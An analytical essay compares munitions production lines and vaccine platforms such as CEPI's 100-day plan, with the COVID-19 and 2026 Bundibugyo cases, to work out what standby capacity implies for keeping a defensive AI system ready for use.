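# Standby capacity without stockpiles: what vaccine platforms and munitions production lines imply for a standby AI capability

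## Stockpiles, standby capacity and the arithmetic of a surge

Standby capacity is the ability, paid for in advance, to produce or activate something after the need appears. The alternative is to stockpile finished goods. Governments hold several important defences as standby capacity. A health agency cannot store a vaccine against a virus that nobody has seen yet, but it can pay for a method of making vaccines and a factory that can switch to a new one. A defence ministry that cannot afford enough missiles for a long war can keep a production line running slowly and speed it up when war comes.

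The same idea could apply to AI. In normal times, a government or company may prefer bounded tool AI, which performs set tasks under human direction, to autonomous AI, which pursues goals for long stretches without human direction. It may still want an autonomous system available within days, in case of an attack that people with tools cannot handle. A model stored on a disk may not be ready in time if the owner has never tested it in place or settled who may authorise its use, because that work would have to be done during the emergency.

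Vaccines and munitions provide some evidence, because governments have needed both at short notice. In 2026 they again needed vaccines for an epidemic of Bundibugyo virus, a relative of Ebola virus, and munitions for the war between the United States and Iran.

The central organisation on the vaccine side is the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international body that funds vaccines against epidemic threats. CEPI's *The 100 Days Mission* sets the goal of having a vaccine ready for initial authorisation and large-scale manufacture within 100 days of recognising a threat. The goal became intergovernmental in 2021, when Britain held the G7 presidency and its prime minister asked the group how to speed up the response to the next pandemic. An independent panel led by the scientist Patrick Vallance answered that June with the Pandemic Preparedness Partnership's *100 Days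 Mission to respond to future pandemic threats* (2021), which extended CEPI's vaccine target to tests and treatments. G7 leaders welcomed the report at their summit in Carbis Bay.

The US munitions industry sells mainly to one customer, whose orders rise in wartime and collapse afterwards. According to Cancian's *Industrial Mobilization* (2020), the government encouraged defence firms to merge when budgets fell at the end of the Cold War, and 15 of them became four. Spending has since risen again, and *Is the Industrial Base on a Wartime Footing?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the increase in munitions contracts since the 2010 budget year at 330 percent.

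### Lines, platforms and what counts as a surge

Much of the vocabulary comes from military logistics. *The D to P Concept* (Scott, 1970) sorts production lines by their state on the day a war begins. A hot line already makes as much as the war will consume. A warm line runs at the lowest economical rate, regardless of wartime needs. A cold line has stopped, but its owner maintains the plant, generally for less than 1 percent of its replacement cost. If no line exists, someone must build a plant or convert a civilian one.

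A production line stays warm by running at its minimum sustaining rate. Cancian quotes the Pentagon's budget guidance, which defines this as the rate needed to hold the line open while keeping "a base of responsive vendors and suppliers". The suppliers matter as much as the line, because a factory that stays open and maintains its tools can still be unable to make anything if the firm that made one of its parts has gone out of business.

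Studies differ in what they call a "warm" production line. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, 1993), a study for the Pentagon by the research institute RAND, used the word for a line with all its tools in place, a caretaker staff and no work going on. In Scott's terms that is a cold line in good repair. A later RAND study, *Ending F-22A Production* (Younossi, Brancato and colleagues, 2010), used it for a line that still builds a small number of aircraft. This sense is more useful because a line that makes something every month keeps the workers and suppliers that an idle line loses.

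A surge is a time-limited rise in output that leaves the civilian economy alone, while mobilization converts civilian industry and labour to emergency production. Loidolt (2025), in *Ukraine, the U.S. Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis-Era Munitions Production*, draws this distinction because planners tend to think only of peacetime business and the Second World War, with nothing in between. Mobilization is powerful but slow. According to Cancian, the United States began expanding its war industry in 1938 and needed five years before its forces could meet the German and Japanese armies on equal terms. Cancian doubts that a future war would come with that much warning. Without it, the country would have to rely on the capacity it already has.

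The closest equivalent to a warm line in medicine is a vaccine platform, a reusable method of making vaccines in which only the part specific to the pathogen changes. A manufacturer that has made and licensed one vaccine on a platform knows most of the process for the next one.

A standby AI capability is an AI system, usually one able to act autonomously, that its owner keeps ready for defence but not in operation. It has features of both stock and capacity. The trained model is a finished product that costs almost nothing to store or copy, but running it requires inference compute (the computing power a trained model uses when it works), people who know the system, and access to the networks it is supposed to defend. Without these, the model is more like a cold production line than a stockpiled missile.

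### When capacity beats stock, and when it does not

Scott described three ways to supply an army through a war. A country can pile up huge stocks and hope to win before they run out. It can buy at wartime rates in peacetime, which could bankrupt it, since ammunition has little use in peace. Or it can hold enough stock to last until production catches up with consumption, and rely on production from then on. Scott recommended the third, and the literature on medical supply has reached much the same conclusion. In 2022, the US National Academies named stockpiling and "capacity buffering" as the two physical ways to prepare for a shortfall in medical products.

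The case for capacity is strongest when nobody knows what the threat will be. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership distinguished known pathogens from "Disease X", a completely novel one. Researchers can do years of work on known pathogens in advance and perhaps store the product. There is no product to store for Disease X, so a government can own only the means of making one beforehand.

Scale is another reason. Sodhi and Tang's *Rethinking Industry's Role in a National Emergency* argues that the US national stockpile failed to supply enough protective equipment and ventilators during COVID-19, and that no national reserve could have done so from inventory alone. Pandemics are so large and so rare that a reserve big enough for one would sit unused for decades, and much of it would expire.

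Expiry and obsolescence both weaken the case for stockpiles, but obsolescence also weakens the case for idle capacity. Loidolt points out that munitions makers increasingly use commercial electronics, which go out of production long before the weapon leaves service. A missile in storage already contains its chips, but the owner of a line that stopped ten years ago may find that nobody sells them, and then has to redesign the part and prove that the new version works. Obsolescence is therefore an argument for keeping capacity in use instead of holding stock, but only a weak one for keeping idle capacity.

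Stockpiles are better than standby capacity when the threat is known and arrives before any production line can start. Scott's examples were nuclear war and the air defence of North America, both of which planners expected to be intense and short. Production after the first day hardly matters in such a war. Stockpiling is also easier when planners can work out how much they will need. Before the 1967 war, Israel could list the tanks and aircraft it would have to destroy and set aside ammunition accordingly. The United States had treaty commitments all over the world and could not know whom it would fight or where. The same reasoning applies to software. If a cyberattack does all its damage in an hour, only defences already running will help, and a system that takes two days to activate is useful only against what follows.

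### Time to effect

How fast a response is depends on more than how fast the factory is. The time to effect, T, runs from the appearance of the threat to the point where the response makes a difference, and it is the sum of six stages:

**T = t₁ + t₂ + t₃ + t₄ + t₅ + t₆**

Here t₁ is the time for detection, t₂ for decision, t₃ for restart, t₄ for qualification (proof that the product or plant meets the standard required for use), t₅ for the ramp to a useful rate of output, and t₆ for delivery. T equals the sum of these when the stages run one after another. If stages overlap, for example because a manufacturer starts production before the trial results are in, T is shorter, but someone bears the risk that the product does not work.

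Published targets usually cover only part of this sum. The Pandemic Preparedness Partnership counts from the day the World Health Organization declares an international emergency, while CEPI's original target ran from the sequencing of the pathogen. In January 2020 those two events were 20 days apart, and the Partnership counts 307 days to the first authorised COVID-19 vaccine where CEPI counts 326. Both starting points came after the first patients had reached hospital in Wuhan in December 2019. The target for day 100 is that vaccines should be "ready to be produced at scale", so most of the ramp-up in production and nearly all of the delivery come later. Even if the mission succeeded completely, most of the world could still wait well beyond day 100 for a dose.

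In munitions, restarting production often takes far longer than everything else. The US Army ordered new Stinger anti-aircraft missiles within 20 days of receiving the money in May 2022, but production had stopped, and deliveries were not expected until at least mid-2026. Birkler found that restarting production typically takes 18 months or more even for simple items such as ammunition, and three to four years for armoured vehicles and aircraft. The aircraft figures rest on only seven actual restarts and four planned ones, but nothing in Loidolt's more recent cases suggests that restarts have become faster.

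Some of that time is avoidable. Birkler recommended a "smart shutdown", in which the government pays the contractor closing a line to keep the tools and documents, film the assembly work and interview the people who did it, so that people new to the work could resume it years later. The cost is small, sometimes less than that of disposing of the tools under government rules. Contractors will not do this unprompted, because they would be paying to store bulky equipment for an order that may never come.

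As production ramps up, workers get faster with practice, and in most manufacturing the labour needed for each unit falls by a steady percentage every time total output doubles. Birkler found that the first unit from a restarted aircraft line took about half the production labour of the original line's first unit, but that restarted lines then improved more slowly than the original lines had.

Because the stages add up, effort is best spent on the longest one. Cutting the decision from 20 days to two barely shortens the total if the restart takes three years. With a standby AI system, the decision could well be the longest stage. Loading a model onto waiting computers may take hours, in which case a two-week argument over who has the authority to use it would take up most of T.

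### The scarcest input

Once a line is running, its output depends on whichever input is in shortest supply. If each unit needs an amount aᵢ of input i, and xᵢ of that input arrives each month, then monthly output Q is

**Q = min (x₁/a₁, x₂/a₂, …, xₙ/aₙ)**

A plant with seekers for 900 missiles and rocket motors for 400 can make only 400 missiles. It needs more motors to make more, so extra seekers, floor space or money for the plant will not raise output. Scott called the parts whose lead times limit the whole production schedule "pacing components", and noted that a weapon and its ammunition may reach full wartime output on quite different dates.

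Critical parts for American munitions tend to come from very few firms. Loidolt cites a Pentagon review of 35 important munitions in which 98 percent of the critical components from the lower tiers of the supply chain had a single supplier or only one possible supplier. The scarcest input is often the solid rocket motor, which has almost no commercial market. Many missiles need these motors, so two missile lines that could each double their output alone may be unable to do so in the same year. Loidolt also describes a 1982 exercise in which the Pentagon concluded that six months of surge would add a negligible amount, because of parts with long lead times, scarce specialised equipment and subcontractors who were the only source of a component that limited the rate of production.

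Cancian's study gives a rough measure of how much a surge shortens the time needed to replace a weapon's whole inventory. The Pentagon's budget documents list, for each weapon, a factory's output on a single eight-hour shift five days a week and the most it could make with the tools it has. Across major programmes, moving from the first rate to the second cuts the average replacement time from 14.4 years to 8.7. That is less than the two-thirds cut expected if three shifts tripled output, partly because of the lead time before output can rise at all and partly because tooling and floor space run out before workers do. For example, the army wanted 639 Apache helicopters. One shift could build 98 a year, and the maximum was 144, with a year's lead time. The line would deliver 98 in the first year and the other 541 over 3.76 years at the higher rate, so replacement would take 4.76 years, against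 6.5 with no surge.

These figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Cancian could use data from only 35 of the 75 major programmes other than ships, and many programme offices seem to have calculated their surge rate by tripling the single-shift rate, with no sign that anyone had checked whether the plant could reach it.

If one input holds back the whole line, a modest sum spent on that input can do more than a large sum spread across the line. Cancian suggests looking for places where a single machine tool or support for one supplier would unblock a whole programme. Finding these bottlenecks before an emergency is difficult, and Loidolt reports that defence officials often cannot see far down their own supply chains. The owner of a standby AI system would have a shorter list to check, with computing power, trained operators and access to the defended networks near the top. But a single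 missing input would still hold back the system, since even a large reserve of processors is of no use until the operators can log in.

### The bridging stock

Stock and capacity meet in a single quantity. The bridging stock, B, is what has to be in storage on the first day to cover demand until output catches up. It equals the accumulated gap between the two:

**B = Σ (Dₜ − Qₜ), added up over every month t until output matches demand**

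Dₜ is demand in month t and Qₜ is output. The formula expresses Scott's rule that supplies on hand must last until production equals consumption. The right size for a stockpile therefore depends on production as well as demand. According to Scott, once consumption is known, the target depends almost entirely on the state of the production base.

An invented example shows how strong the effect is. Suppose an emergency creates demand for 1,000 units a month, and a cold line needs 24 months to restart and another 12 to climb evenly to full rate. The line makes nothing for the first 24 months, which leaves a shortfall of 24,000 units. During the climb it makes half of what is needed on average, which adds another 6,000 and brings the required bridging stock to 30,000 units.

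Suppose the line was warm, making 300 units a month, and climbs evenly to 1,000 over six months. The monthly gap starts at 700 and falls to zero, averaging 350, so the bridging stock is 2,100 units, one fourteenth as much.

The length of the emergency matters as well:

| Length of the emergency | Total demand | Stock needed with a cold line | Stock needed with a warm line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1,000 | 1,000 | about 640 |
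| 3 months | 3,000 | 3,000 | 1,575 |
| 6 months | 6,000 | 6,000 | 2,100 |
| 24 months | 24,000 | 24,000 | 2,100 |
| 36 months or more | 36,000 or more | 30,000 | 2,100 |

In the first month, even the warm line covers only about a third of demand, and the rest has to come from storage. The cold line contributes nothing in an emergency that lasts two years or less. The warm line's advantage is small at first and grows each month the emergency lasts.

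Shelf life changes the comparison again. If a unit keeps for five years, holding 30,000 of them in date means replacing 6,000 a year, or 500 a month, which is more than the 300 a month that kept the other line warm. A large perishable stock behind a cold line is therefore not really stable, because either the line runs to refresh the stock and is no longer cold, or the stock goes out of date.

The formula gives a finite answer only if the production line can eventually meet demand. If demand were 1,500 a month and the plant could never make more than 1,000, the shortage would grow by 500 every month, and any bridging stock would run out in a long enough emergency. Scott called expected consumption the key factor and admitted that for new weapons it rests on "guesstimates". Scott also warned that the bridging stock must be additional to goods already in transit or in depots. Those goods keep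 the supply pipeline full, so an army that also counts them as bridging stock will run short at the front even though its records show enough.

### Whether standby capacity is worth its cost

A warm line costs money every year, and in most years nobody needs it. It is worth having if

**C < p × L**

where C is its yearly cost, p the chance in any one year that the need arises, and L the loss avoided by responding sooner. L is easy to overstate. It is the difference between the damage with the standby capacity and the damage with whatever response would have happened anyway. The whole damage of the emergency is the wrong figure, because a slower response would have prevented some of it. L also shrinks if the capacity does not work when called on.

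Birkler's study estimates that closing the M-1 tank's production facilities and later bringing them back to a high rate would cost roughly $1 billion. Keeping them open would require building at least about ten tanks a month at $5 million each, or $50 million a month. After 20 months, that would cost as much as closing and restarting the line. Birkler concluded from this and similar rough calculations that closing the line properly is cheaper if a gap in orders is likely to last two years or more.

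That comparison leaves out the value of time, as Birkler recognised. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of needing a surge in tanks were 5 percent a year. The warm line costs $600 million a year, so L would have to exceed $12 billion. Avoiding the cost of a restart would account for $1 billion of this. The other $11 billion would have to come from having tanks sooner, and whether that is plausible depends on the war. The tanks the line produces also have value, which lowers C. For parts of naval reactors, where a stopped line could mean ten years or more before the first delivery, Birkler thought the high yearly cost might be justified.

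The answer also changes if orders are certain to return. A warm line is much better value when somebody wants its output than when it runs only to stay open. *F-22 Options Presented*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported RAND's comparison of ways to buy 75 more F-22 fighters. Uninterrupted production would cost $13.7 billion, a warm line $17.7 billion, and stopping and restarting up to $19 billion. RAND took the order for 75 aircraft as given, so everything the warm line made counted towards it. For the tank, RAND assumed essentially no demand for what the line would produce in the meantime.

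Loidolt (2026), in *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production*, calls preparations of this kind an insurance policy and concedes that they can look wasteful if no crisis comes. The comparison is fair, but insurers can estimate the risk of fire from past records, whereas p for wars and pandemics is mostly a matter of judgment. L is not much more certain, though published estimates of the lives a faster COVID-19 vaccine would have saved run to millions. One way around this is to work out how likely the need must be to justify the capacity, which is worth its cost if p is greater than C/L. If a delay in tank production would cost $50 billion, the warm line is worth keeping at any yearly chance above 1.2 percent. Someone deciding whether to pay for a standby AI system would have to use the test in this form, because there is no record of comparable emergencies from which to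 estimate p.

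## Vaccine platforms and the plan for a vaccine in 100 days

A vaccine platform saves time because scientists can do part of the work before anyone has seen the new virus. In the COVID-19 pandemic, that part was mostly manufacturing. Moderna made its first batch six weeks after the virus's genetic sequence was published, then needed another ten months to test the vaccine and get it authorised. CEPI's plan for a vaccine in 100 days therefore depends on changing what regulators accept as evidence at least as much as on making doses faster.

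### From a genetic sequence to a vial

A vaccine shows the immune system a harmless piece of a pathogen, the antigen, so that the body can recognise the pathogen later. One established method is to make the antigen in cell cultures, which requires developing new cells for each vaccine. In *SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccine Design Enabled by Prototype Pathogen Preparedness*, Corbett, Edwards and colleagues (2020) estimate that producing the cells and a protein fit for human trials takes more than a year. The newer platforms instead deliver genetic instructions that the recipient's cells use to make the antigen.

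In an mRNA vaccine, the instructions are a strand of messenger RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's code to the part of the cell that builds proteins. Designers first choose an antigen. For a coronavirus, this is the spike, the surface protein the virus uses to enter cells. The spike changes shape as the virus fuses with a cell, and a vaccine works better if the immune system encounters the spike in its earlier shape. Designers therefore replace two of the spike's amino acids with proline, another amino acid, to hold it in that shape.

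Workers next make a DNA template that encodes the altered protein. An enzyme copies the template into mRNA in a vessel without living cells. Workers add a chemical cap to one end of each strand, then purify and filter the product. They mix it with four kinds of fatty molecule in a slightly acidic liquid, and the fats close around the mRNA to form tiny particles that carry it into cells. Finally, they neutralise the acid, add sugar to protect the particles during freezing, filter the liquid again and fill the vials. Corbett and colleagues used these steps to make material for animal studies. Doses for people go through the same main steps under stricter controls.

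ChAdOx, developed at the University of Oxford, is a chimpanzee adenovirus in which researchers have replaced a gene the virus needs to multiply with the gene for the antigen. The cells used in production supply the missing gene, so the virus multiplies in the factory but not in the person vaccinated. *Critical Path to First-in-Human Batches of ChAdOx Vectors, Including for Emergency Response* (Peralta Alvarez, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Oxford team gets from DNA to a first batch. The team inserts the antigen gene into the adenovirus's genome and puts that DNA into producer cells, which begin to make the virus. They then isolate a single genetic line of the virus, because a mixture could contain defective variants, and grow it until they have enough "seed" virus to infect the cells in a production tank.

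Growing the vaccine in the tank, purifying it and filling the vials take less than 14 days in total. Producing the seed beforehand takes weeks, and two of the standard safety tests afterwards involve watching cell cultures for about 45 days. One test checks for contaminating viruses and the other for vaccine virus that has regained the ability to multiply. For the first COVID-19 batch, the contamination checks included a panel of genetic tests for known human viruses, which gave results in under a week. The team has since also shortened seed production and tried the faster method on a vaccine against Junin virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever in South America. Peralta Alvarez and colleagues conclude that a first batch could be ready about 60 days after a new sequence appears.

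*Accelerated and intensified manufacturing of an adenovirus‐vectored vaccine* (Joe, Segireddy and colleagues, 2023), another Oxford study, extends the estimate to mass production. By day 60 the team would have 10,000 doses for trials and could send seed virus to factories around the world, which could release fully tested vaccine 35 days later. The calculation assumes that plant, staff and materials are ready, and that managers start each step before the test results from the previous one are in. The experiments behind it used cultures of 3 litres or less to represent tanks of up to 2,000 litres. To save more time, Joe and colleagues suggest keeping producer cells growing continuously at 50 to 200 litres, in effect a small warm production line, so that production can begin when the seed virus arrives.

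### What carries over from one vaccine to the next

When the antigen changes, a manufacturer keeps its equipment, trained staff, suppliers and recipes. Many quality tests also carry over, because the size of the fat particles or the presence of bacteria depends little on which antigen the vaccine encodes. Much of the safety record carries over as well. According to CEPI's *Delivering Pandemic Vaccines in 100 Days* (2022), Moderna could draw on toxicology and monkey studies from its work on Zika, MERS (Middle East respiratory syndrome, caused by another coronavirus) and other viruses. CEPI proposes that regulators approve a master file on the unchanging parts of a platform in advance, so that developers don't have to resubmit the same data in an emergency.

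For each new antigen, developers must repeat the work that depends on it. They have to choose the antigen, find the right dose, show that it produces an immune response and eventually show that the response prevents disease. They also have to look for harms particular to that antigen. Researchers have linked some older killed-virus vaccines against measles and respiratory syncytial virus to worse disease in vaccinated children who later caught the infection. Corbett and colleagues checked for this effect by infecting mice that had received vaccine doses too small to protect them, and found no sign of it.

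A platform removes most of the restart time, t₃, and part of the qualification time, t₄, but not the part of t₄ that concerns the new antigen. Qualification of a standby AI system would probably divide in a similar way, into tests that its owner can run in normal times and tests that depend on the particular attack.

The antigen can also interfere with manufacturing. Some antigens slow the adenovirus's growth in producer cells, which favours mutants that no longer make the antigen and would therefore make a weaker vaccine. Oxford's producer cells suppress the antigen gene during production. *Manufacturing a chimpanzee adenovirus‐vectored SARS‐CoV‐2 vaccine to meet global needs* gives this as one reason the process can stay much the same whatever the antigen. In the experience of Peralta Alvarez and colleagues, though, suppression reduces the problem but does not always prevent it.

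### Prototype vaccines for families of viruses

Choosing the antigen is easier if somebody has already made a vaccine against a related virus. CEPI's *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days* counts about 260 viruses known to infect people, from roughly 25 families. Mammals and birds may carry another 1.6 million undiscovered species of virus. Developing a separate vaccine for each virus isn't feasible, but working on vaccines for 25 families is manageable.

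Under the viral-family approach, developers pick representative viruses from each family and solve the main problems of vaccine design for those. CEPI envisages up to 15 candidate vaccines in the most complex families, a handful of which would go on to human trials. The complete library might hold as many as 100 prototypes. CEPI staff wrote in 2023 that each would need at least a trial of safety and immune response, so that regulators have human data to refer to when a related virus appears. Developers could then use the prototype unchanged if it also protects against the new virus, or replace its antigen with one from the new virus.

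This will work better for some virus families than for others. CEPI concedes that knowledge of one virus does not always transfer to its relatives, or even to later variants of the same virus. After decades of research there is still no vaccine against HIV, and a future pandemic virus could be as difficult. Companies also have little reason to develop the library's prototypes, since most would be for diseases that never cause a pandemic and would probably never be sold.

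### How COVID-19 vaccines took 326 days

COVID-19 is the best evidence for the approach so far. Before 2020, the researchers behind the Moderna vaccine used the MERS virus as their prototype coronavirus. They found that the two-proline change stabilised the spikes of MERS, the original SARS virus and a coronavirus that circulates widely in people. They also showed that an mRNA vaccine encoding the altered MERS spike protected mice from a lethal dose of the virus.

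When Chinese scientists released the new virus's sequence on 10 January 2020, the team applied the same change within 24 hours, on a computer and without new experiments. Production of material for human trials began within five days of the release, alongside the animal studies. The first batch was ready on day 42, and the first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. If the virus had come from a family that nobody had studied, the team would not have already known what it did about the spike and would have had to learn it by experiment.

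Oxford had a similar head start. The group had already used its adenovirus for a MERS vaccine, and according to *Adenoviral vector vaccine platforms in the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, it put the SARS-CoV-2 spike gene into the same backbone. *The story behind the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine success*, published by the British research funder UKRI, describes this step as "copying and pasting" and cites more than a decade of earlier funding. CEPI had committed up to $19 million to ChAdOx vaccines against MERS, Lassa fever and Nipah virus. The US government had awarded Moderna up to $125 million in 2016 for work on Zika.

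The Oxford vaccine still took longer to reach a vial. *Rapid development map for the ChAdOx1 nCoV vaccine (AZD 1222)* dates the start of seed production to 28 January and the start of clinical batch manufacture to 17 March, so the seed alone took seven weeks. *Manufacturing a COVID-19 vaccine*, from the university's Clinical BioManufacturing Facility, records that the batch passed its final checks on 22 April and that the first volunteers had their injections the next day, in a building about 20 metres away.

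The table shows the first three vaccines authorized by a "stringent" regulator, the World Health Organization's term for agencies whose judgment other countries rely on. Days are counted from 11 January, as in CEPI's count. Phase III is the large trial that tests whether a vaccine prevents disease.

| Vaccine | Platform | First human dose | Start of phase III | First authorisation by a stringent regulator |
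|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | day 103 | day 198 | day 326 |
| Moderna | mRNA | day 65 | day 198 | day 342 |
| Oxford-AstraZeneca | ChAdOx | day 103 | day 138 (combined phases II and III) | day 354 |

Human trials and review took most of this time. If Moderna had injected its first volunteer on the day the sequence appeared, and every later step had taken as long as it did, authorisation would still have come on day 277. Faster manufacturing alone could not have brought any of the three vaccines close to 100 days.

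The trials were already very fast. Phase III took about four months for the leading vaccines, compared with the usual two to four years. Pfizer merged phases II and III and had enrolled 30,000 people by day 54 of the study. It prepared its data for analysis within 22 hours of the last entries, which normally takes three to six weeks. Across the industry, companies cut the waiting between steps, such as handovers and committee meetings, from roughly 12 months to less than three weeks.

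Companies also started manufacturing before they knew whether their vaccines worked. Oxford had no commercial-scale plant, so AstraZeneca took on its vaccine at the end of April and began large-scale production in early summer, while phase II was still running. *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race* reports that Oxford had started transferring the manufacturing process to five sites in four countries before that agreement. If the trial had failed, the money spent on those doses would have been lost, but manufacturing early did not put patients at greater risk.

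### CEPI's plan for day 100

In November 2022 CEPI published its plan, drawn up with the consultancy McKinsey after interviews with 46 people, half of them from vaccine developers. By the plan's first estimate, a developer that combined the best practice from each COVID-19 programme, but still had to complete phase III before authorisation, would take 250 to 300 days. Getting to 100 days requires doing the work in a different order.

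| Stage | COVID-19 vaccines | Best practice combined | 100-day plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, laboratory work and first batch | 9–14 weeks | 5–7 weeks | about 30 days |
| Early human trials | 13–19 weeks | 13–15 weeks | about 60 days, in one expanding trial |
| Phase III | about 16 weeks | about 15 weeks | continues after authorisation |
| Filing and review | about 5 weeks | about 3 weeks | about 10 days |

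Much of the time saved comes from work done before the outbreak. Besides the library of prototypes, the plan calls for a standing network of trial sites and laboratories, with protocols already written and volunteers already registered. Regulators would decide in advance what evidence they would accept in different kinds of emergency, and CEPI estimates that such preparation could save about a month. Factories for several platforms would stay operational or hold reserved capacity under contract, ready to start production within days or weeks.

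Other work would run in parallel. Toxicology studies in animals normally come before the first human dose, but with enough data from earlier vaccines on the platform, they could run alongside human trials. Manufacturers would prepare commercial production while making the first clinical batches, which would save about two months. Regulators would review trial data as they arrived, leaving only about a week's work at the end.

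A few steps would become shorter. If a prototype already existed, designing the vaccine could take two days. A single-dose vaccine would avoid the 28-day wait for a second dose that is included in the calculation of 250 to 300 days. The eight-week estimate for the human trial applies to a single-dose vaccine in favourable conditions.

On the published figures, the stages do not quite fit into 100 days. CEPI allows about 30 days for the first stage but says elsewhere that manufacturing the clinical batches could take five to seven weeks, even with good experience of the platform. With 60 days of trials and 10 of review, Moderna's 42 days would bring the total to 112, and the 60 days that Oxford now expects for ChAdOx would bring it to 130. The plan therefore has no slack, though overruns this small would not matter much in a pandemic.

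The estimates are also less certain than the table suggests. Most of the time savings are based on the judgment of industry experts, and a team of CEPI's own staff settled the final figures. According to the methods section, the savings depend on tight coordination that is "unlikely to happen spontaneously". The plan, which was tested in the 2026 Bundibugyo epidemic, also sets 100 days only as a default goal for a serious outbreak, with real cases expected to take from 100 days to more than 300.

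### Whether a vaccine can be ready without an efficacy trial

An efficacy trial needs people to fall ill, and no platform can change that. Researchers give some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo or another vaccine, then compare how many in each group catch the disease. If the rate is r₁ among the vaccinated and r₀ among the rest, efficacy is

**E = 1 − r₁/r₀**

The trial can estimate this ratio only after enough people have become ill. Suppose it needs 150 cases in an unvaccinated group of 15,000. If one person in 200 falls ill each month, there are 75 cases a month and the trial takes two months. If the rate is one in 10,000, it takes more than eight years. In 2020 AstraZeneca ran trials in South Africa and Brazil because too few people in the Northern Hemisphere were catching COVID-19.

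This is a difficulty for the 100-day plan, which aims to have a vaccine while the outbreak is still small. If surveillance and containment work well, a trial will have fewer cases to count. A trial also has a minimum length, because a full immune response takes 14 to 21 days to appear and some diseases take a long time to develop after infection.

CEPI replies that regulators should not wait for efficacy data before first authorising the vaccine. At day 100 they would have early safety results, measurements of the immune response in volunteers, and the record of the platform and the prototype. On that basis they could authorise the vaccine for the people at highest risk, who would probably benefit most. Trials would continue, and regulators would extend the authorisation to other groups as evidence of protection came in. CEPI limits this route to "sufficiently grievous situations", such as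 a virus that spreads easily and kills a large share of those it infects.

Immune measurements are useful only if researchers know which response protects people. In one method, immunobridging, researchers find the antibody level that protects animals and check whether the vaccine produces a comparable response in humans. Regulators already accept something similar for seasonal influenza vaccines, which manufacturers update without a new efficacy trial each time. But influenza vaccines have been used for decades, and researchers would have much less evidence for a new virus. Researchers could also deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers. This needs fewer people, but it could kill some of them if doctors have no treatment, and preparing such a study currently takes too long to help.

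China and Russia set a partial precedent in the summer of 2020, when they authorised vaccines on safety and immune data alone. CEPI says they did so without evident harm, but no stringent regulator followed them. Their experience only weakly supports the plan, because a policy can turn out well a few times and still be too risky. The process also took longer than 100 days. The Chinese company Sinopharm gave its first human dose on day 92 and received emergency authorisation in China on day 193. Its trials and review therefore took 101 days even without waiting for efficacy results, compared with 70 in CEPI's plan.

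The reply is reasonable for a severe epidemic, in which delay also kills people. But a vaccine "ready" on day 100 would have passed a lower standard than the one authorised on day 326. Doctors would know that it seemed safe in early trials and produced an immune response, but not how well it prevented disease. They might also have trouble persuading people to take it, and CEPI warns that safety concerns or disappointing efficacy after an early authorisation could damage public trust. The case for the plan is strongest when scientists have already studied the virus's relatives and know what a protective response looks like, and much weaker when the virus comes from a neglected family.

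### What 100 days might have been worth

CEPI's *What will it take?* (2022) uses case counts to show what was at stake. The world had recorded just over 2 million cases by day 100 of the COVID-19 count, in April 2020, and almost 70 million by the time the first vaccine was authorised in December.

Barnsley, Olivera Mesa and colleagues (2024) give a more careful estimate in *Impact of the 100 days mission for vaccines on COVID-19*, a study led from Imperial College London. They used a model that moves people between groups (susceptible, exposed, infectious and recovered) and fitted it to each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number for the period. They then ran it again with vaccination starting on 20 April 2020, 232 days earlier than in reality. The earlier start would have prevented a further 8.33 million deaths by the end of 2021 (95 percent range 7.70 to 8.68 million),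 or 57 percent of the world's excess deaths in the period.

Lower-middle-income countries would have benefited most, with 4.80 million of the deaths averted, because many of them had vaccinated few people when the delta variant arrived in 2021. High-income countries would have had only 1.33 million fewer deaths, since their actual vaccination campaigns had already prevented most of the deaths that vaccines could prevent. Low-income countries would have had 260,000 fewer deaths, partly because their populations are smaller and younger.

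The central estimate moves each country's real roll-out, including its shortages, 232 days earlier. Even with the shortages, this is optimistic about manufacturing. In 2020 companies spent those 232 days building up production and making doses in advance, and the real campaigns depended on that work. For the same campaigns to start in April, factories would have had to be ready before the pandemic or within its first 100 days. According to CEPI's own plan, manufacturing would be the likely bottleneck after day 100. The 8.33 million figure therefore reflects both a faster vaccine and a much earlier supply of doses. In the model, vaccination also spreads through the population as it did in 2021, whereas under CEPI's plan people at lower risk would have to wait for more evidence.

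Other scenarios assume better supply or delivery. In one, manufacturing does not limit vaccination, and every country starts on 20 April. In another, stronger health systems and fairer distribution let every country vaccinate 40 percent of its people in the first year. Together, these improvements raise deaths averted to 11.01 million. Barnsley and colleagues think this combination is unlikely in practice, because governments with so much vaccine would probably have lifted restrictions sooner.

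The estimate of 8.33 million deaths prevented also assumes that countries kept their restrictions for as long as they did in reality. If they had lifted them within two months of reaching their vaccination targets, the faster vaccine would have prevented 5.76 million deaths, but countries would have spent an average of 70 fewer days under restrictions. The model leaves out China and cannot predict how earlier vaccination would have changed the evolution of new variants. CEPI paid for the study, although the researchers say they had full freedom over its design.

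Even heavily discounted, these figures would justify a large investment. The study values the years of life saved in the central case at $14.35 trillion, which can stand for L, the loss avoided by responding sooner. CEPI's five-year plan costs $3.5 billion, or $700 million a year. If that were enough to achieve the goal, it would be worth spending at any yearly chance of a similar pandemic above about 1 in 20,000. The full cost would be much higher because of the warm factories, trial networks and surveillance, but even at 100 times as much, or $70 billion a year, the break-even chance would be only about 0.5 percent a year.

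## The 2026 Bundibugyo outbreak as a test of the 100-day plan

Bundibugyo virus is one of four viruses known to cause Ebola disease in people. Scientists identified it in 2007, and before 2026 it had caused two small, short outbreaks. *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026), from Gavi, the alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, explains that no vaccine existed because researchers considered the virus rare and concentrated on its relative, Zaire ebolavirus. That virus had caused most earlier outbreaks, including the West African epidemic of 2014–16.

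On 15 May 2026 the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus in the east of the country. It has since become the second-largest Ebola epidemic on record. The World Health Organization's bulletin series *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) recorded 515 confirmed cases in the DRC by 6 June, 5,794 by 26 August, and 12,550 by 2 December, with 6,209 deaths.

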